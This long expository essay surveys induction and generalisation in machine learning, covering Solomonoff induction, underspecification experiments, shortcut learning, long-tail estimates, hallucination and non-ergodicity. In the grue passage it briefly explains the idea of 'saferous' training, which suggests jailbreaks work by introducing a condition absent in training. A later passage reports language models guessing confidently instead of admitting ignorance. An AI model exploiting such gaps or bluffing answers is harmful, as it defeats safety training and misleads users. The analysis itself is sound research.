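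They measure how accessible information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. For someone with only paper, the shortest pointer to *Hamlet* may be the full text. For someone with an internet connection it is a one-line command, and for someone who knows the play by heart it is the title. A learner's information vantage point is everything it can reach this way. The new version of Solomonoff's predictor gives more weight to programs that are short when they can look up anything in that vantage point.

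The theorem compares this predictor with any rival program, on any data:

regret ≤ (information about the data in the rival's code that the vantage point lacks) + a constant

The information term is the number of bits the rival's code would save in describing the data, for someone who already has everything in the vantage point. If the rival's code happens to contain next year's football results, the rival will beat the predictor at forecasting football, and the term is larger to allow for that. A billion random settings unrelated to football would add nothing to the term. The older bound used the rival's whole length instead, so it guaranteed almost nothing against a very large program.

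A second theorem shows that if a short program generates rival predictors, even using random numbers, the information they contain about the data is on average no more than the program's length plus a constant. Assuming that an engineer's thinking is itself a computation, the engineer can give a system more data or better access to existing data, but cannot invent a predictor that reliably does much better from the same starting point.

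The same reasoning changes the toy model of evolution, which started with every possible rule equally common. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that real chemistry doesn't produce every rule equally often, because molecules form simple computing arrangements more readily than complicated ones. The first population would therefore have already favoured short programs, and selection could build on that bias.

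Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal predictor can still be wrong and that their theorem does not guarantee accuracy. If the available information doesn't point to the right answer, even the best predictor fails. Some researchers design agents to be cautious because even this ideal predictor must remain uncertain. The result is most useful to engineers for diagnosing failures. For example, some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If the ideal predictor would avoid that mistake given the same photographs, a better algorithm could avoid it too. Otherwise, no algorithm can be expected to do better, and the remedy is more information.

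If human reasoning is a computation, a person can do much better than the ideal predictor only by having information that the predictor lacks. A lasting human advantage in unfamiliar conditions would therefore have to come from richer background knowledge or from real machines falling short of the ideal, not from a kind of learning that is impossible for machines in principle.

### Incomputability and the choice of language

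Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument because the argument applies only to predictors that a computer can run. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, since no general method can determine which programs will eventually produce more output. Sterkenburg concludes that the escape has little practical value, because any version we can run loses the guarantee of succeeding on every computable pattern. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) summarises Sterkenburg's earlier work as showing that no computable approximation keeps any of the ideal's optimality properties. The logical claim therefore still holds for every learner that anyone could build.

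Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the ideal is a standard for comparison, and that approximations to it keep weaker guarantees. One can run all programs in parallel and give each a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of length. The resulting predictor competes with every rival that is both short and fast, but the slowdown grows exponentially with the rival's length. A factor of about a million for a 20-bit rival may be tolerable, but for a 100-bit rival the factor is about 10^30. Sterkenburg also objects that any predictor counts as an approximation of the ideal if we choose the programming language to suit it. Advice to approximate the ideal is then empty until someone specifies which approximations are better in the short run.

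The choice of language is also a problem for the ideal. A language with a built-in command for "reverse the label if the corner is yellow" could make the swapping rule as short as the plain one. The standard reply is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translating program. Changing the language therefore adds at most the translator's length to a program, and at most a constant to the number of errors.

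*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a guarantee that holds only up to a constant can be weak. If a language has no program shorter than m bits, there is no guarantee that the predictor will make fewer than m errors, so it may be wrong at every one of the first m steps. The problem is worse for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the same kind of mixture to choose actions. Leike and Hutter build a language in which AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from a given routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields tolerable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that this belief is wrong. In a game that rewards correct guesses, it can stay with a routine that is right one time in three, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but report that a serious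 attempt to define a natural one failed.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer that the vantage point can contain translators for every language the learner has access to, so using a better language requires only a short pointer. This works well for a learner with a large library, because its background information is then a matter of fact rather than an arbitrary convention. It helps less if the learner starts with almost nothing, and the constant still matters when data are scarce. Sterkenburg argues that any reason for preferring one language over another amounts to an argument for a particular inductive bias, which universal induction was supposed to make unnecessary.

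### From the ideal to a trained network

Researchers dispute whether today's language models come close to universal induction. Ebtekar and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that they roughly do, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the opposing view in its title. Goldblum and colleagues described one obstacle in 2024, which is that transformers, the networks behind most language models, spend limited computation on each input. This rules out many short programs that take a long time to run. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have since loosened this limit.

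But a predictor that is close to the ideal on average may still do badly on some sources. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose total log loss, averaged over all sources in proportion to their weights in the mixture, is within η bits of the ideal. Its extra prediction error, averaged the same way, is also small, of order η. On a single source of complexity K, however, the extra error can reach the order of η × 2^K, and Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many sources, some predictor this close to the ideal has an extra error that large.

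Their proof places the errors where they barely affect the average loss. For example, the ideal predictor might give some opening string of symbols a probability of 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. The altered predictor copies the ideal one, except that after this opening it makes N 50/50 forecasts. Each of these adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs in only about one in a billion sequences, so the average loss rises by at most N × 2^(−30) bits. If we allow an increase of a thousandth of a bit, N can be about a million. The altered predictor then has almost the same average loss as the ideal one, but in a world that begins with the rare opening, its next million forecasts are no better than chance.

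The proof shows that a nearly perfect average score cannot rule out such predictors, whereas the regret bound for the exact ideal would have. It does not show that real training produces them. Li and Teng also prove that the extra error stays small if no source is much more common in deployment than in training, which they take as a reason to add artificial examples of rare but important tasks. In the example, making the rare opening a thousand times more common in training would cut the longest possible run of blind guesses from about a million to about a thousand. Developers can do this only for rare situations that they have thought of or that their method of generating examples happens to produce.

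## The underspecification argument that finite data leave the learned rule undecided

Li and Teng's altered predictor matches the ideal one until a rare opening occurs. Goodman's "grue" riddle uses the same kind of rule. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims imply different colours for emeralds in 2031.

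Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition seems arbitrary only because of the vocabulary we start with. People whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030 and green from then on) would have to define green as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards, so to them green would be the concept with an arbitrary date in it. Universal induction has the same difficulty with its choice of programming language.

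Aaronson and colleagues answer Goodman by preferring rules that use few features of the input. If the features are the date and the kind of stone, the green rule needs only the kind of stone, while the grue rule needs both. But this works only because the features already separate the date from the kind of stone. A sensor that reported the single feature "emerald before 2030 or sapphire after" would make grue the one-feature rule. Aaronson and colleagues accept that the choice of features can be arbitrary and extend their results to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of features, which removes part of the problem.

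Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety. Suppose developers train a system on safe answers, and some condition E holds throughout training but not in deployment. For example, E might be that every request is in plain English. Define "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe answer in the training data is also saferous, so the developers have trained the system to be saferous as much as to be safe. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing such a condition.

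For any rule that fits a finite set of data, it is possible to construct a grue-like rival that fits the same data but differs on unseen cases, so the data alone cannot determine the rule. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training procedures ever produce such rivals.

### Equal scores, different rules

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other data, because the procedure has no basis for selecting the ones that work well there.

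One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the daily rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal this difference but neither number on its own. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2 per day, and the two early curves are identical. Yet the first pair of values leads to a peak at which about 30% of the population is infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 5%. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, equally good fits gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the fit that the program returned depended on the value of D from which it started searching.

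A model can also fail because its training data reward the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the labels, so one would expect every retrained copy to use it. But if identically trained copies behave differently, something other than the data must have determined which rule each one learned.

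Their experiments look for such differences. They train a model many times, changing little except the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's initial settings. They check that the copies have nearly equal scores on the ordinary test, then give them stress tests made of altered or specially chosen cases. These are some of the results for images and language:

| Task | Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
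|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 network | 50 | 75.9% right, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% right, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Photographs, larger network with more training data | 30 | 86.2% right, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2% right, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Rating the similarity of sentences | 100 | Correlation with human ratings, 0.87 to 0.90 | Reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs, 0.3 to 0.7 |
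| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% right | Reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs, 0.26 to 0.51 |

The stereotype measure is the correlation between a model's gender associations for each job and the share of workers in that job who are women. A model that ignored gender would score about zero. A copy's accuracy was only weakly related to its reliance on stereotypes, so the task evidently did not require them.

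The medical results are closer to deployment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable risk estimates on the four camera types in the training data, but one was markedly less reliable than the other on a fifth type. The evidence from a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Its accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than for the whole test set, but small samples could explain most of this.

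They also retrained copies of a system that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using data on 703,782 patients. To see whether the system relied on hospital routine as well as on the patients' condition, they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that doctors don't need for the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between copies. Two copies that differed only in their random seed each reversed many decisions after these changes, mostly for different patients or at different times. A hospital that had carefully checked one copy would have learned little about how the other responds to a change of routine.

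Some variation between copies is noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times. The highest- and lowest-scoring copies differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set, but the copy that did best on one half of the test images was no better than average on the other half. Such copies are almost equally good, and the gaps between them come from the limited number of test images. Jordan found that copies do differ in quality when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. D'Amour and colleagues also found that their copies differed by more than chance would explain on photographs of objects in unusual settings, but not on the ordinary test.

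### A hundred copies of BERT

The widest spread comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019). They trained 100 copies of one BERT model, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the initial settings of the final layer. On the ordinary test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

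McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to catch models that answer "it follows" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. This trick often works on ordinary examples, but it fails when the first sentence is "the doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences that swap subject and object like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six categories, so most of the disagreement is not visible in the overall average.

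They suggest that training has many possible stopping points, which are equally attractive to a network with weak inductive biases. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later supported this picture. It found that the copies that did relatively well on these sentences and the copies that used the trick ended up in separate "basins", regions of settings with low error that are divided by settings with higher error. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five versions of a larger BERT, each trained from scratch on general text. The seed used in this earlier stage also affected the results, so the final stage is not the only source of the differences.

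These failures support the practical claim more than grue does, because real systems encounter new cameras and swapped subjects. But they do not show that failure was inevitable. The same data and procedure also produced copies that did better, so the learner could reach a better rule, even if the ordinary score gave no reason to choose it.

### When training favours the wrong feature

Retraining reveals underspecification only if the copies disagree. If all 100 copies had used the word-reuse trick, McCoy and colleagues would have found no spread, and every copy would have been wrong. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this systematic case shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails under other conditions where the intended rule would still work.

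One demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules can therefore separate them, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People go by shape, but a simple network learned to go by position. It did well on new pictures that kept the pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched it.

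Something similar happens with real data. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help, because most of the new pictures of cows will also show them on grass.

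A preference for simple rules can make matters worse, as it did for Lattimore and Hutter's learner that saw only strings beginning with 0. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that deep networks' simplicity bias leads them to rely on features that merely happen to correlate with the right answer. For example, grass is plausibly a simpler feature than the shape of a cow.

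Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle colours, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. A student who memorises a chapter may get a better mark than one who understands it. The argument therefore gives little support to the comparative claim. It does show that an ordinary test score is a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere, but an exam mark can also be a poor guide to how a student will do elsewhere.

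### The spread in newer language models

The models in these experiments are small and old by present standards, and more recent evidence on variation between runs is mixed. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, both of which had also become unstable during training.

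Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a question has four equally popular answers, two models choose the same one about 62% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small have not learned many of the answers. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large variation on tests of gender bias, but they attribute it to unreliable tests, whereas D'Amour and colleagues had interpreted similar differences between copies of BERT as real.

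Two models can in principle be equally accurate yet disagree on most of their predictions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two models that are each right 60% of the time but share only 20% of their predictions, the lowest overlap possible at that accuracy.

Results for larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight training runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Scores on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when every run used the same data in the same order, while the models' ability to predict text stayed fairly stable. This resembles the BERT result, where the runs performed similarly on what training measured but differed on other abilities.

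In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. Their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points, far less than the 66 points in the BERT experiment. The paper links this stability to training on large batches, which makes each training step less random. But three runs are a small sample, and an average over many kinds of grammar question could hide a large difference on one of them, as it did with BERT.

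The final stage of training still adds its own variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with different seeds and found that its scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests. That error bar reflects only the limited number of test questions.

Each additional seed requires another full training run, so there is less evidence for larger models. These results show that runs still vary, but they measure the variation mostly on general benchmarks, where a model that has learned a shortcut can do well. They therefore give little idea of how much the largest current models rely on shortcuts, or whether two runs of such a model would rely on the same ones.

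### How far further tests can narrow the choice

Defenders of machine learning can reply that nobody expects the data alone to determine the rule. Inductive biases exclude most candidate rules, more varied data exclude others, and stress tests catch many of the rest. A single labelled photograph with a yellow corner is enough to eliminate the swapping rule. If a million rules remained and each test eliminated half of them, 20 tests would leave about one.

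Some practical evidence supports this reply. Epidemiologists settle the value of D with separate data on how long patients stay infectious. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, they found no loss of ordinary accuracy in a preliminary test. This would be expected if the data had left the choice of rule open, because a developer could then insist on a better rule without lowering the score. Design can also exclude a shortcut. For example, a network that responds to a shape in the same way wherever it appears cannot learn to sort stars from moons by position.

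The calculation with 20 tests assumes that a list of a million candidates includes the right rule and that each test eliminates half of the remaining candidates. Without such a list, we can learn much less from testing. Ebtekar and colleagues' counting proof shows that the rules that pass remain evenly divided among the possible answers for every untested input, and no one can test every possible photograph or sentence. The same applies to "saferous" behaviour. A developer who tests what happens when one condition of training stops holding can infer nothing, by logic alone, about what happens when another does.

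Maier and colleagues go further. Because far more rules fit a finite sample than are right, they expect that models will always apply the wrong rule to some inputs, even as models and datasets grow. But training does not pick rules at random, and they accept that a model will generalise correctly if its inductive bias matches the structure of the world. Developers also don't need to find the one right rule, since a wrong rule does no harm if it agrees with the right one on every case that arises. So although finite data cannot narrow the rules to one, whether models must be brittle in practice depends on how often the remaining rules disagree about cases that matter.

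D'Amour and colleagues compared the results of 100 language models on a dozen stress tests and found that most of the correlations were weak. This suggests that the tests don't all measure a single quality, such as general robustness, and that passing a few of them is weak evidence about the rest. Results on McCoy and colleagues' test, which swaps subjects and objects, had a correlation of between −0.1 and 0.2 with results on each of the others, so a model that did well on it was hardly more likely than the rest to cope with spelling mistakes or negation. Averaging the answers of many trained copies of a model is not a reliable remedy, because some of the copies have learned poor rules. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to the particular trained model and not to its design, so a developer who retrains a model, even on the same data, needs to test it again.

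## The argument from rare events and changing conditions

Different rules can fit the same data, and how often they disagree about real cases depends partly on how often a system meets situations unlike any it has seen. People who expect such situations to keep arising forever tend to conflate two arguments. According to the long-tail argument, the world is stable but contains so many rare kinds of situation that no finite experience covers them all. According to the changing-world argument, the world keeps changing, so the past is a poor sample of the future however much of it a system has seen.

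### How much remains unseen

A system's past experience is enough to estimate the chance that its next situation will be of an entirely new kind, even though it has no record of the kinds it has not met. Alan Turing found a way to do this while working on the Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of past situations whose kind occurred exactly once. If a system has handled 1,000 situations and 200 of them were each the only one of their kind, there is about a 20% chance that the next will be of a new kind.

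The estimate works because, if the cases come independently from one fixed source, their order carries no information. The latest case is new if nothing else in the record matches it. Any case in the record could equally well have come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the average share of cases without a match. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give the expected unseen share after t cases as

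the sum of p(1 − p)^t over all kinds

where p is the probability of each kind. Each term is the chance that the next case is of that kind and that all t earlier cases missed it. The Good-Turing estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/t.

Under Zipf's law, the second most common item on a list is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Words in natural language roughly follow this pattern, according to *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025). Suppose that a million kinds of situation follow it too. The most common kind then makes up about 7% of all situations, and the rarest about one in 14 million. The formula gives these results:

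| Situations met so far | Chance that the next is of a new kind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 31% |
| 1 million | 15% |
| 10 million | 2.6% |
| 100 million | 0.0009% |

Up to a million situations, each tenfold increase in experience lowers the share by only about 16 percentage points. The share then drops steeply because even the rarest kinds have started to appear. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) finds the same late change in its model, where the error from unseen features eventually falls exponentially if the number of features is finite.

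With an endless list, there is no such drop. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Marcus Hutter analyses a learner that only memorises what it has seen. According to the summary of his result in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), if the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + a), the learner's error after n examples falls roughly as n^(−a/(1 + a)). Halving the error takes eight times as much data when the frequency exponent, 1 + a, is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as much when it is 1.1. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured exponents of about 1.5 for a set of programming problems and about 1 for two sets of ordinary text, so the slow case is realistic.

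Berend and Kontorovich prove that the unseen share tends to zero if the source stays the same, even if the list of kinds is infinite. For a finite list, they also give an upper limit that holds whatever the frequencies are. With a million kinds and 100 million cases, the expected unseen share is at most 0.37%. No such general limit exists for infinite lists, because for any rate of decline towards zero, some source has an unseen share that declines more slowly.

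The Good-Turing estimate is also least informative about very small risks. An estimate of zero is nearly right if the true share is one in a million, but it is useless to an airline that needs to know whether the share is one in a million or one in a billion. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no method can estimate the unseen share with a small relative error for every possible source.

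### What a single example is worth

A learner that has met a kind of case only once must decide how far to trust that one example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that in a long-tailed world it is wrong to follow the traditional advice and ignore examples that do not fit the general pattern. In Feldman's sense, a model memorises an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have otherwise.

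An example that appears only once in the training data may be an outlier, of a kind so rare that it will practically never recur, or it may belong to an atypical kind that makes up about one case in n, where n is the number of training examples. A learner cannot tell which from a single example. When frequencies have a long tail, the atypical kinds together make up a substantial share of future cases, so a learner does best by memorising all the one-off examples, including the useless outliers.

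Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds with Zipf-like frequencies. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, so about 17% of future cases will be of kinds the learner has never seen. With ten equally common labels, a guess on those cases is right a tenth of the time, so even the best possible learner is wrong on about 15% of new cases. A learner that does not fit the single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

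Some training methods protect privacy by limiting how much any single example can affect the model, which also prevents memorisation. Feldman cites models trained this way that scored 98% and 82.7% on two standard sets of digit images, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models with ordinary training. Other experiments found that the examples these private models miss are mostly outliers or atypical cases. This fits the theory, although limiting each example's influence could reduce accuracy in other ways.

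The unavoidable 15% depends on the assumption that the learner cannot infer the label of an unseen kind from the kinds it has seen. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a learner can sometimes combine memorised rare cases to handle new ones. A driver who has met one flooded road and one failed traffic light may cope with a flooded junction where the lights are out. The share of situations in which a system fails can therefore be much smaller than the share it has not seen.

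The size of the tail also depends on what counts as a kind. If two photographs are of the same kind only when every pixel matches, nearly every photograph is the only one of its kind and the Good-Turing estimate is close to 100%. If the only kinds are cats and dogs, the estimate is zero. The useful grouping puts cases together when experience of one helps with the others, and Feldman notes that this depends on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. The size of the tail therefore depends partly on the learner, and a better inductive bias can shorten it.

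### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so knowing a million birthdays does not help anyone work out the next person's. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use such arbitrary facts to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They prove a result about models that have learned to predict text, a stage called pretraining, but have not yet been trained further in how to answer questions. Such a model's rate of false answers on arbitrary facts is, roughly, at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear in the text many times.

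Turing's estimate applies directly, because the share of facts seen once indicates how many more the model has never seen. Text that mentions somebody's birthday usually gives a date, so a model that imitates the text well also gives one, even when it has never seen that birthday, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the share of facts seen once. For birthdays and 100 million training examples, these total about 2 percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18%. The theorem then subtracts a further term for how far the model's probabilities depart from those in its training text.

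An earlier version of the theorem gave a limit that weakened as the body of text grew, which left open whether more data could solve the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that gives some probability to statements outside its training text will, with high probability, produce some false ones. They also prove that adding data alone does not prevent this while the model still makes new statements. Their proof assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums or grammar, where seen examples help a learner judge unseen ones.

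None of this makes false answers inevitable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it imitates ordinary text badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but adds that a model can abstain from answering them. Any learner will face questions it cannot answer, but one that abstains from them is not brittle in the narrow sense, because it signals that it has failed.

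Current training does not reliably produce such warnings. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and stated the scoring rules in each question. When the rules were equivalent to one point for a right answer and minus three for a wrong one, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Their scores improved when the researchers had each model answer twice and decline to answer if its two answers disagreed. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests, which reward guessing because they give no credit for admitting ignorance.

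### Exceptions without end

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described a related difficulty, the qualification problem, in a 1980 paper on common-sense reasoning. An exact rule for when a rowing boat will get people across a river must include the conditions that the boat has oars, that the oars are not broken and that the boat does not leak. No rule with a finite list of exceptions is complete, because a reader can always think of another condition. McCarthy proposed that a machine assume nothing is abnormal and withdraw its conclusion if it gets evidence to the contrary. The machine can then act without a complete list, but it will still fail if the boat leaks and it has no evidence of the leak.

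An incomplete list of exceptions may still cover almost everything that happens, because the exceptions people think of last are mostly ones they have seldom or never met. Berend and Kontorovich's result implies that in a stable world, the total probability of all the kinds of case a learner has not met shrinks towards zero as it gains experience, even if there are infinitely many of them. On the long-tail argument, then, the failure rate should keep falling, perhaps very slowly. The argument gives no reason to expect a collapse, and it doesn't show whether a system that meets something new will fail badly, do slightly worse or ask for help.

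A falling rate may still be too high. If one situation in 100,000 is new, a service that handles a million situations a day will meet ten new ones daily. If the service grows faster than the rate falls, the daily number of failures will rise even though the system is improving. A few of those failures may also cause most of the harm, and neither the unseen share nor the regret bound measures harm. Driverless taxis are an obvious place to check whether the rate keeps falling. The long-tail argument is a plausible but modest version of the practical claim, and it applies to people as well.

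### The claim that the past never represents the future

All these results assume that the data come from a fixed distribution, but new situations can appear. No amount of driving in 1990 would have included a rented electric scooter swerving out of a cycle lane, because that situation did not yet exist, even as a rare event.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base a proof that human-level general AI is impossible on changes of this sort. They divide the world into systems that explicit equations can capture and complex systems, which evolve, depend on context, never settle into equilibrium and have no stable set of possible states. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, so faster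 hardware would not help.

The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. A process X is ergodic in the relevant sense if its average along one long history equals its average over all possible histories:

the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) ∫ X(t) dt from 0 to T = E[X]

The process is non-ergodic if its average over time does not settle, or has a real chance of settling on a value other than E[X]. Observations then depend on where the process started and what has happened since. Landgrebe and Smith compare an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere over time, with the same bottle when someone shakes or heats it.

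Another example in this argument is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If many people start with £100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about £13,000, because a few become enormously rich. Someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52p, so a player who relied on the average over all players would be ruined.

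The argument extends to machine learning because the guarantees of learning theory hold only for new cases from the training distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if a process is non-ergodic, the future will contain cases outside that distribution, so low training error guarantees nothing about future performance. They hold that human behaviour and its environment are always non-ergodic.

### Whether non-ergodicity prevents learning

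A learner can succeed without a guarantee, and in the gamble it would. Anyone who records the multipliers instead of the player's wealth sees 1.5 about half the time and 0.6 the other half, and soon learns the whole rule. The player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the process that produces it never changes. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, because it contains a recurring pattern, which they think real complex systems lack. That reply is fair, but the argument then depends on the absence of patterns, which non-ergodicity does not establish.

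A non-ergodic process can still be learnable from finite experience. For example, somebody picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, and then tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the average over both coins is 50% heads, while every sequence of tosses settles at 90% or 10%. A learner that watches 100 tosses will still predict the rest about as well as anyone could, because it only needs to know which coin was picked.

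Universal induction's regret bound holds for any sequence of data, ergodic or not. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the bound only compares the learner with other programs, and that in their view no program models a complex system adequately. But they also accept that partial models exist, and give language models' mostly correct grammar as an example. The practical question is then how well partial models work and where they fail, which an argument that no complete model exists does not answer.

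Critics have also objected that a brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if known. They reply that a simulation would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, along with the environment that acts on them. Even a perfect simulation, they add, would reproduce one history and would not predict an open world. Another objection is that large neural networks can represent almost any function. They answer that the theorem behind this claim applies to a fixed function on a bounded range of inputs and does not show that training will find it. Both replies succeed in showing that the objections do not prove adequate machines are possible, but they do not prove that such machines are impossible.

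The most awkward objection for Landgrebe and Smith is that people also learn from a finite past in the same non-ergodic world, yet they cope. They answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. They add that much practical skill is unconscious, so no training data could capture it. But an adult has decades of experience and an inherited nervous system, so "without any preparation" can only mean without preparation for that particular situation. If such general preparation is enough for people, non-ergodicity does not by itself prevent a finite learner from coping. The difference between people and machines then depends entirely on the separate premise that nobody can model or reproduce what brains do.

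Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on tests whose material is constantly renewed and absent from their training data. They cite a set of programming tasks, drawn partly from private code, on which leading models scored roughly 23% at its release, compared with more than 70% for similar models on an older public set. They concede that the new tasks were also harder. A score of 23% on unfamiliar code is hard to reconcile with the idea that the past carries no useful information about new cases. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models keep showing some measurable ability on such tests, and that flawed benchmarks do not show that general AI is impossible.

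### A regime that training never included

A weaker version of the changing-world argument survives these objections. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers a world that switches at random between two regimes, calm and crisis. If π is the share of crisis cases in the training data and q is their share in the future, then for any model

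future error − training error = (q − π) × (crisis error − calm error)

Suppose a model errs on 5% of calm cases and 45% of crisis cases, and crises make up 2% of its training data. Its overall error rate is 5.8%. If crises rise to 20% of cases, the error rate rises by 0.18 × 40, or 7.2 percentage points, to 13%. It would not rise if the mix of cases stayed the same, or if the model did equally well on calm and crisis cases.

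Poudel then proves a limit on learners whose training data contain no crises. As with the yellow corners, two possible worlds can look identical in training but require different answers in a crisis. In at least one of them, the learner's error therefore exceeds the best achievable by a fixed amount, which depends on how likely a crisis is and how different crises are. More calm data never reduces this amount. Once the training data include crises, the worst-case excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of roughly independent stretches of data.

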